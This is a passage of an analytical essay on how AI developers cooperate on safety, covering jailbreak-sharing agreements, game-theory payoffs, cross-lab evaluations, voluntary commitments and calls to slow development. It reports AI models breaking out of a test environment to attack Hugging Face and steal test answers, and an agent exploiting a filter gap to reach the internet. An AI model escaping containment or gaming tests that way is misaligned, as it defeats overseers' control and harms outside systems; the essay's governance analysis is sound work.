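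| Low exposure | Yes: anonymity and limits on punishment | Yes: customers cover the cost and cannot leave | No: careful companies bear costs that others avoid |
| Low advantage | Yes: hiding a common hazard wins no customers | Mostly: savings, but no customers to win | No: companies save money and keep their membership |
| Shared downside | Yes: a crash frightens all passengers | Yes: one accident can close or bill every plant | Partly: Bhopal hurt everyone, but most pollution is local |

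Boeing had much more to lose than the airlines did from sharing safety information, because disclosing what it knew about MCAS would have cost it a great deal in sales.

In all three industries, one firm's accident could hurt its rivals at least somewhat. This was true even in chemicals, where the industry's programme failed to cut pollution. AI developers face the same shared risk, but these cases suggest that it is not enough to make cooperation work. Airlines and nuclear utilities also made it easy for firms to cooperate or damaging for them to refuse.

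AI developers are in much the same position as airlines when they share some kinds of information. For example, a developer loses little by warning the others about a trick that makes every company's models ignore their safety rules. A neutral organisation, either an independent body like MITRE or the developers' own forum, could hold such reports and remove names, but with so few developers the details of an incident might still reveal where it happened. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its own most advanced model shortly before release is closer to Boeing's position. A voluntary system is likely to miss such a fault unless the law requires disclosure or insiders report it.

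Developers could also copy parts of INPO. They are few enough that their chief executives could meet and see one another's ratings, and they could agree to share the cost of any member's accident, as reactor operators must. But AI developers are not monopolies, and no federal law gives a regulator the power over them that the NRC has over reactors. Without such a regulator, a developer that ignored its inspectors might suffer only embarrassment, which did not change Philadelphia Electric's behaviour for more than two years.

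In all three industries, companies cooperated on information or standards, but none of these efforts included an agreement to limit how fast they expanded. The only race here to bring out a new product, between Boeing and Airbus, led to concealment. Most of the cooperation began only after a disaster. AI developers could also learn from accidents that the public and the industry survive, but they would need to cooperate beforehand to prevent one that they would not survive.

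## Sharing safety information between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, does for AI developers part of what MITRE does for airlines. It launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers.

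### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: ways of defeating a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
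- Threats: people or groups who try to break into models or manipulate them, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum provides confidential channels and legal terms that protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. It also connects the teams at each company that work on the same risk. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use what they learn only to make AI safer, for example by improving safeguards, testing their models, or training a model on the information to close a known safety gap. This rule reassures companies that share information, but it would be hard to enforce because researchers who have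 learned how a rival's model works cannot forget it when they move to other projects.

The three categories don't cover training methods, the pace of a company's research or its release plans. The agreement also doesn't oblige members to report anything. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so a jailbreak that every member has fixed may still work on their models. In February 2026 the Forum announced a plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

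How much the members share is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. But the Forum was reporting on its own work, and it did not disclose how many reports members had sent, how many of the six had contributed or how quickly anyone had fixed a fault. Without figures like those NASA publishes on its aviation reports, outsiders cannot tell whether members share often or two companies supply most of the information.

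The Forum may find it easier to produce such figures in future. In November 2026 it proposed a scale for grading AI jailbreaks, similar to one that security engineers use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale grades a jailbreak by how much it lets a user do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks in each grade without revealing how any of them worked.

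### Why some information is cheap to share

Suppose firm A discovers a jailbreak that also works on firm B's model. A has fixed its own model and is deciding whether to warn B. If someone used the jailbreak to cause a disaster with B's model, B would lose 50 and A would lose 30, because the public would trust AI less and governments would tighten the rules for everyone. A warning lowers the chance of such a disaster by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 5 to B and 3 to A. A would lose 1 by preparing the warning, so it gains 2 overall, even if B never returns the favour.

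Now suppose A has instead discovered a training method that makes models both safer and more capable. Telling B brings the same safety benefits, but B can also use the method to take business worth 8 from A. If each firm has one discovery of the same kind, the payoffs are:

| | Jailbreaks | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 7 each | 7 each |
| Only A shares | A gets 2, B gets 5 | A gets −6, B gets 13 |
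| Neither shares | 0 each | 0 each |

The two firms gain as much from exchanging training methods as from exchanging jailbreaks, because the business they take from each other cancels out. But each firm does better by sharing its jailbreaks whatever the other does, while training methods create a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm does better by withholding its own.

Repetition can solve the dilemma if each firm values the next round at least 6/13 (about 0.46) as much as the current one. This threshold rises with the value of the secret to a competitor. If sharing the method would lose A business worth 30 instead of 8, the next round must be valued at least 0.8 as much as the current one. Firms will also struggle to punish a rival for withholding reports, since they cannot see what it withheld.

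Sharing jailbreak reports is in A's interest only if a disaster at B would hurt A. If B's customers would move to A after the disaster and bring it business worth more than 20, A would do better to withhold the reports. The same is true if A cares mainly about its lead.

Reports about dangerous capabilities fall between the two examples. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, others can prepare for similar models, but they also learn how far ahead the developer is. The Forum's agreement covers such warnings. A count of these reports would be the most informative, because members have the strongest reasons to withhold them.

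### Who pays to find the flaws

In the example, A had already found the jailbreak. Finding one takes skilled staff and computing power, and a firm may prefer to let its rival do the work. Suppose both models have the same undiscovered flaw and a search for it costs 6. Each firm gains 5 if the flaw is fixed in its own model and 3 if it is fixed in its rival's, for a total of 8. If A searches and then warns B, B gets 8 and A gets 1, after subtracting 6 for the search and 1 for the warning. If both search, each gets 2. If neither does, both get 0.

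This is a game of chicken, in which each firm wants the other to search. If the search costs between 7 and 15, neither firm will do it alone, although the two together would gain from it. An agreement to share can therefore lead firms to test less, even if they all share whatever they find.

One solution is for the two firms to split the cost of one search and one report, in which case each gets 4.5. The Forum's members have done something similar by developing common test questions about biology and cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

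Another solution is to shut out firms that do not contribute. The agreement shuts out non-members, but the Forum has not announced any minimum contribution for members. Excluding a firm also leaves its users exposed, and someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the least protected model. The Forum therefore has a reason to give outsiders the most urgent warnings but keep its jointly developed tools for contributors.

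### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through an API, which let it send prompts and read replies without seeing how Anthropic had built the models.

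OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score on a test of protecting a secret password. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered more often but made up more facts. In one case, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that a user was trying to trick it and that it should not reveal a password, then revealed it.

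The summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures, but OpenAI's other three models were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any model.

These comparisons are rough. OpenAI's testers had developed many of their trick prompts against OpenAI's own models, so the Claude models may have weaknesses that those prompts missed. OpenAI also had to correct for errors by the software that graded the answers. Little that OpenAI learned about its own models surprised it, because it was already working on most of the faults Anthropic found, but it found some of Anthropic's more unusual tests useful, such as those on whistleblowing.

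Neither company had to expose its newest work, because the exercise covered only models that were already public. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* notes that Anthropic did not test GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. By the time the companies published their results on 27 August, GPT-5 was out and OpenAI could point to improvements on several of the faults, which made publishing less embarrassing than it would have been a few months earlier.

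Even this limited access carried some commercial risk. That same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude to help build new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The ban concerned a different team at OpenAI, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that it had nothing to do with the safety tests. But a company that opens a model to a rival's testers has to trust them not to share what they learn with colleagues who build competing products.

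Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that the deal reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. The same two companies had completed a voluntary exercise the year before, so Ehsan goes too far in blaming the collapse on a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. Still, the collapse suggests that one successful exchange was not enough to make the practice routine.

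### The collaboration of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as a precedent. The other two companies did not immediately comment.

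Lehane did not say what information, if any, the three companies were exchanging. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been discussing a joint standards body since before 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing. Some of the work Lehane described may therefore have been about future rules rather than current dangers. The airline precedent also applies better to hazards that all developers share than to faults in one company's models.

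### Embarrassment and liability

A company may look careless if it reports its own accident, whereas reporting a jailbreak in everyone's models makes it look competent. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed a few days later that its own models were responsible. The models had broken out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

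OpenAI published its preliminary findings early "to help defenders understand what happened", according to a statement quoted by Common Dreams. It deserves some credit for this, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done if nobody outside the company had noticed.

By August every major AI developer had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That makes each admission less embarrassing, since customers can't easily punish a company for a problem all its rivals share. The details still matter to other developers. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, whereas someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access. To avoid both accidents, a developer would need to test the strength of its barriers and check that staff had set them up correctly.

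Companies can also limit embarrassment by controlling what others publish about them. Antonelli (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing control over safety reports and that evaluators saw this as a risk to their independence. A company might reveal more to evaluators if it could block publication, but the public would then have less reason to trust the reports.

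Fear of liability can stop a company from sharing a warning even when sharing would otherwise benefit it. In the jailbreak example, A gained 2 by warning B. If there were a 3% chance that a court would use the warning as evidence and order A to pay an extra 100 in damages, the expected damages would be 3 and A would do better to say nothing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear lawsuits, penalties or losing ground to competitors. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents, so that telling a rival about a near miss does not oblige a company to tell the government as well.

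Aviation supports part of this argument, since reports began to arrive only after NASA took over collecting them from a regulator that could punish pilots. But the Forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting rules, so the Forum is not a neutral judge of how narrow the rules should be. AI developers could accept an arrangement like aviation's, under which they would share near misses in confidence but have to report serious incidents to the government.

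### When the information itself is dangerous

Some safety information is an information hazard, meaning it could cause harm if it reached the wrong people. A description of a jailbreak can help a developer block it but can also help a criminal use it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 18% with ten. Admitting more developers to the Forum would protect more models but also make leaks more likely, so the Forum may have to share the most dangerous details with fewer companies than receive its general warnings.

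OpenAI and Anthropic faced an extreme case of this problem in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

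The two companies published the warning but kept the methods secret. An attacker could use a published method immediately, while defenders may need years to replace the cryptography in their systems. Each company gave up the prestige of publishing a major discovery but avoided helping people attack systems it uses itself.

The two companies' choice resembles a stag hunt. If both stay silent, defenders gain time, but if one expects the other to publish, staying silent would protect nobody and lose it the credit. The government could have helped each trust the other, because both were consulting it about the timing. The companies have not said whether they also showed each other their methods.

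The companies acknowledge that secrecy can only delay others, pointing out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They have not revealed exactly when they made the discoveries, which may make it harder for outsiders to work out the methods but also keeps competitors from learning which company was first.

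## Shared safety standards and the White House accord

A developer may need to warn a rival only once, but a safety standard requires the same work on every model the developer builds. Firms' willingness to follow a standard depends largely on what happens to a firm that ignores it. Some standards are useful to a firm only if it follows the same ones as its rivals, so a firm that ignores them mainly hurts itself. Other standards cost money to follow, so a firm can save money by ignoring them.

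### A standard that rivals wanted to match

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Until then, programmers often had to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and tool, so five model families and 1,000 tools could need 5,000 connections. If everyone follows one protocol, each model family and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 1,005.

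OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced in April that Gemini would support it. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Rivals then had less reason to fear that Anthropic would change the protocol to suit its own models.

Suppose two firms each get a payoff of 5 if both use MCP, 4 if both use some other protocol, and 1 if their choices differ. Once both use the same protocol, neither gains by switching alone, so they don't need trust or the threat of punishment to keep using it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the firms would mainly argue about whose protocol to use.

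Precautions within such a standard are harder to establish. In the 2025 versions of MCP, authorisation (checking who may use a tool) was optional. A tool without this check can still work with every model, so its maker saves effort and may lose nothing until someone misuses the tool. The spread of MCP is good evidence that rival developers can agree on technical details, but little evidence of whether they will make sacrifices for safety.

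### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company look for dangerous faults in a model before its release, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

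At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu both signed.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts the voluntary White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal safety system. Researchers who compared companies' earlier promises with their actions found large gaps.

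Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

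The researchers could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, and a company may keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their models, but a rival could not have checked whether they were keeping their word.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published the frameworks promised in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have raised their scores substantially by adopting what rivals had already promised. Few frameworks gave numerical limits for acceptable risk or defined the model abilities that would make the company pause. The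 grades cover written plans, and a company may do more or less than its plan requires.

The Seoul promises set no penalties, and if a company disputed what it had agreed to, no independent body existed to settle the matter. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

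### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they are obeying the EU's AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign must show this some other way. The Act legally requires companies to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. Starting in August 2026, it lets the European Commission fine model makers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

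Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The table compares the main American developers' decisions on four sets of standards, including the September 2026 accord.

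| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Fines for breaches | None | None | Yes, under the AI Act | None |

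Meta refused only the standard that a regulator could use against it. That fits the idea that companies sign most readily when breaking a promise has few consequences. But xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the others, so the burden of safety requirements was probably not its main objection. Copyright rules can restrict what a company trains its models on, which may matter more to its business than an extra round of tests.

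### Clauses about what rivals do

Several developers have written into their safety frameworks that they may do less if a rival does less. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Its framework would require OpenAI to confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

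Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that precautions do much less good if only some developers take them, and that its own precautions might depend on what other developers adopted. In its framework of the same month, Meta classed a risk as critical only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival already offered the same dangerous ability, the risk from Meta's model might not count as critical.

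Anthropic used to promise to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough, although a footnote allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

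These frameworks also gained some legal force in January 2026, when California became able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Even a small fine gives a company a reason to promise less, or to write down its exceptions in advance.

Such escape clauses can persuade a firm to make a promise it would otherwise refuse. In the stag hunt at the start of this reference, a firm that promises to be careful whatever happens needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful too. But if the firm can switch to racing as soon as its rival does, it never ends up worse off than if it had raced from the start.

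This argument assumes that the firm sees what its rival does and responds immediately. Suppose that five developers each release four models a year, and that each release has a 2% chance of looking like a breach, rightly or wrongly. The chance of at least one apparent breach in a year is then 33%. If all five developers may relax their safeguards in response, one careless or misunderstood release can lower the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits how far its standards drop, but if every firm stays only slightly stricter than the least careful one, all their standards end up close to that firm's.

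OpenAI's four conditions also omit a return to full safeguards once the rival improves, which tit for tat requires. Without that return, the rival has less to gain by improving.

How much danger a firm adds by relaxing its safeguards after a rival has done so depends on the type of risk. A criminal who wants help making a weapon needs only one unprotected model. If the first such model creates a 10% chance of disaster, a second might raise it only to 11%. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each system brings its own risk. Two independent 10% risks combine to 19%, so the second firm adds almost as much danger as the first. Clauses that allow firms to respond to rivals this way are therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. OpenAI's clause covered both biological weapons and AI that improves itself.

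### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one of signatures. President Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

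According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
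- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The reference to hacking followed a series of testing accidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

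Several layers of checking can catch far more than one. Suppose a company's controls miss 10% of dangerous faults, the internal team overlooks 30% of those, and the outside auditor overlooks half of the remainder. Only 1.5% of the faults get past all three. But this works only if the layers fail for different reasons. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company never thought to test for some danger, its controls can miss that danger and still pass every audit.

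Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar objection, telling the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Three months earlier, *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) made the broader argument that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

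The companies also gave up little by signing, because they already followed several of the practices. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the leading developers had internal controls before the accord, and that these sometimes failed, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack. A promise to continue existing practices can still be useful if it stops a company from cutting back when money is short, but it can only do that if someone would notice the cutbacks.

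The fourth layer could be more valuable. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, years of warnings to managers achieved little until the industry's inspectors wrote to the board. A committee that hears directly from auditors might act sooner. But OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, and on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee can help only if it receives such warnings and can overrule executives. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the independence of any such committee there depends partly on him.

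### A first step or a substitute for law

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the accord sets no penalties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that safety advocates do not accept moral force as a substitute for enforcement. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards". The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not reduce its members' pollution while it relied on companies to assess themselves. The accord improves on that by using outside auditors.

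People in the room also seem to have wanted different things from the accord. Amodei told the meeting that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He later described the agreement to reporters as only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it "a start". But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, in Basu's account, and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

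The text allows for either view. It says that turning the four layers into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but sets no date. State and federal draft rules already include controls against hacking and the use of outside auditors, so legislators could easily build on the accord. Opponents of new rules could equally cite it as proof that none are needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that if governments treat voluntary commitments as a permanent solution, they will get a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability".

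Within days, Trump said the White House was considering a ten-person safety committee, and by 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The companies' actions since the signing are harder to credit to the accord. The Frontier Model Forum published its scale for grading jailbreaks in November, but the Forum is three years older than the accord. The October talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about control over safety reports could even weaken the third layer if the outcome lets a company block what its evaluators publish. OpenAI had also cancelled a model release the day before the signing because of safety concerns, so at least one signatory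 was willing to hold back a model without the accord.

The accord does not describe what signatories should do if one of them breaks it. Because it does not require companies to publish their audits, the others might not even find out. The companies could solve this problem with little extra effort by sharing their auditors' findings at the regular meetings, as nuclear operators' chief executives see one another's ratings. A firm that neglected its controls would then at least have to explain itself to its rivals. The companies could also agree on what the auditors should look for, so that none of them set the criteria for its own audit.

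These changes would make the accord a better standard for careful work, but each developer would still choose its own speed. Gan notes that this would be true even if Congress required all four layers.

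## The call of September 2026 to slow AI development

Seventeen days before the companies signed the accord, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all said publicly that AI development should slow down. By early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some training, but neither had done so under an agreement with a rival.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

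On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's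 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", according to the extract posted by Reece (2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A company could support that option without giving anything up. OpenAI did so in a statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow AI development because AI had begun to speed up work on its next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling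 stronger ones. Now he thought that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each developer gives outsiders, such as METR's staff, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
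3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was to let outsiders see its work. It remained free to choose its own speed. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training. Letting outsiders see the work could still help with pacing later by making it harder to race in secret.

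### What the endorsements promised

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour, without committing SpaceXAI to anything.

Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with a post that said "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This was a real commitment, but Altman did not say when it would start or who the evaluators would be, and it did not limit how fast OpenAI could develop AI.

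Demis Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He chairs Google DeepMind but does not run its parent company, Alphabet, and he promised nothing on Alphabet's behalf.

In a stag hunt, such statements can help by making each firm more confident that the others will hold back. But a firm that intended to keep racing also had reasons to make them. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act against AI, and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Rivals could therefore learn little about a firm's intentions from its endorsement alone.

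### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got onto the internet during a training run. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the system that turns website names into addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. On 25 September it announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. The pause ended on 1 October.

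"Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI said, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to look for others by attacking its own system. Its monitoring had worked better than its filter. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

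This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and it expected to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI did not make the pause depend on what its rivals did. A purely self-interested firm might have done the same, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and stricter rules. Still, OpenAI stopped work on its best models for several days while its competitors were free to continue.

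### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators during the autumn (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

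Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

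Customers would have noticed little change in the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that OpenAI and Google also kept releasing frequent updates. But models take months to build, so companies had probably done much of the work on these before September. Release dates in 2027 will be better evidence of whether any company slowed down.

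### How much time the measures buy

Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during six weeks without pretraining. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that the six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. In a footnote quoted by Rojas, Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all", whereas the forecasters' estimate implies that it will make up more than 90%.

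The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. The table gives estimates of how much waits of different lengths would delay three milestones. Lifland gives medians and assumes that the wait applies to every improvement in the models.

| | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
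| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

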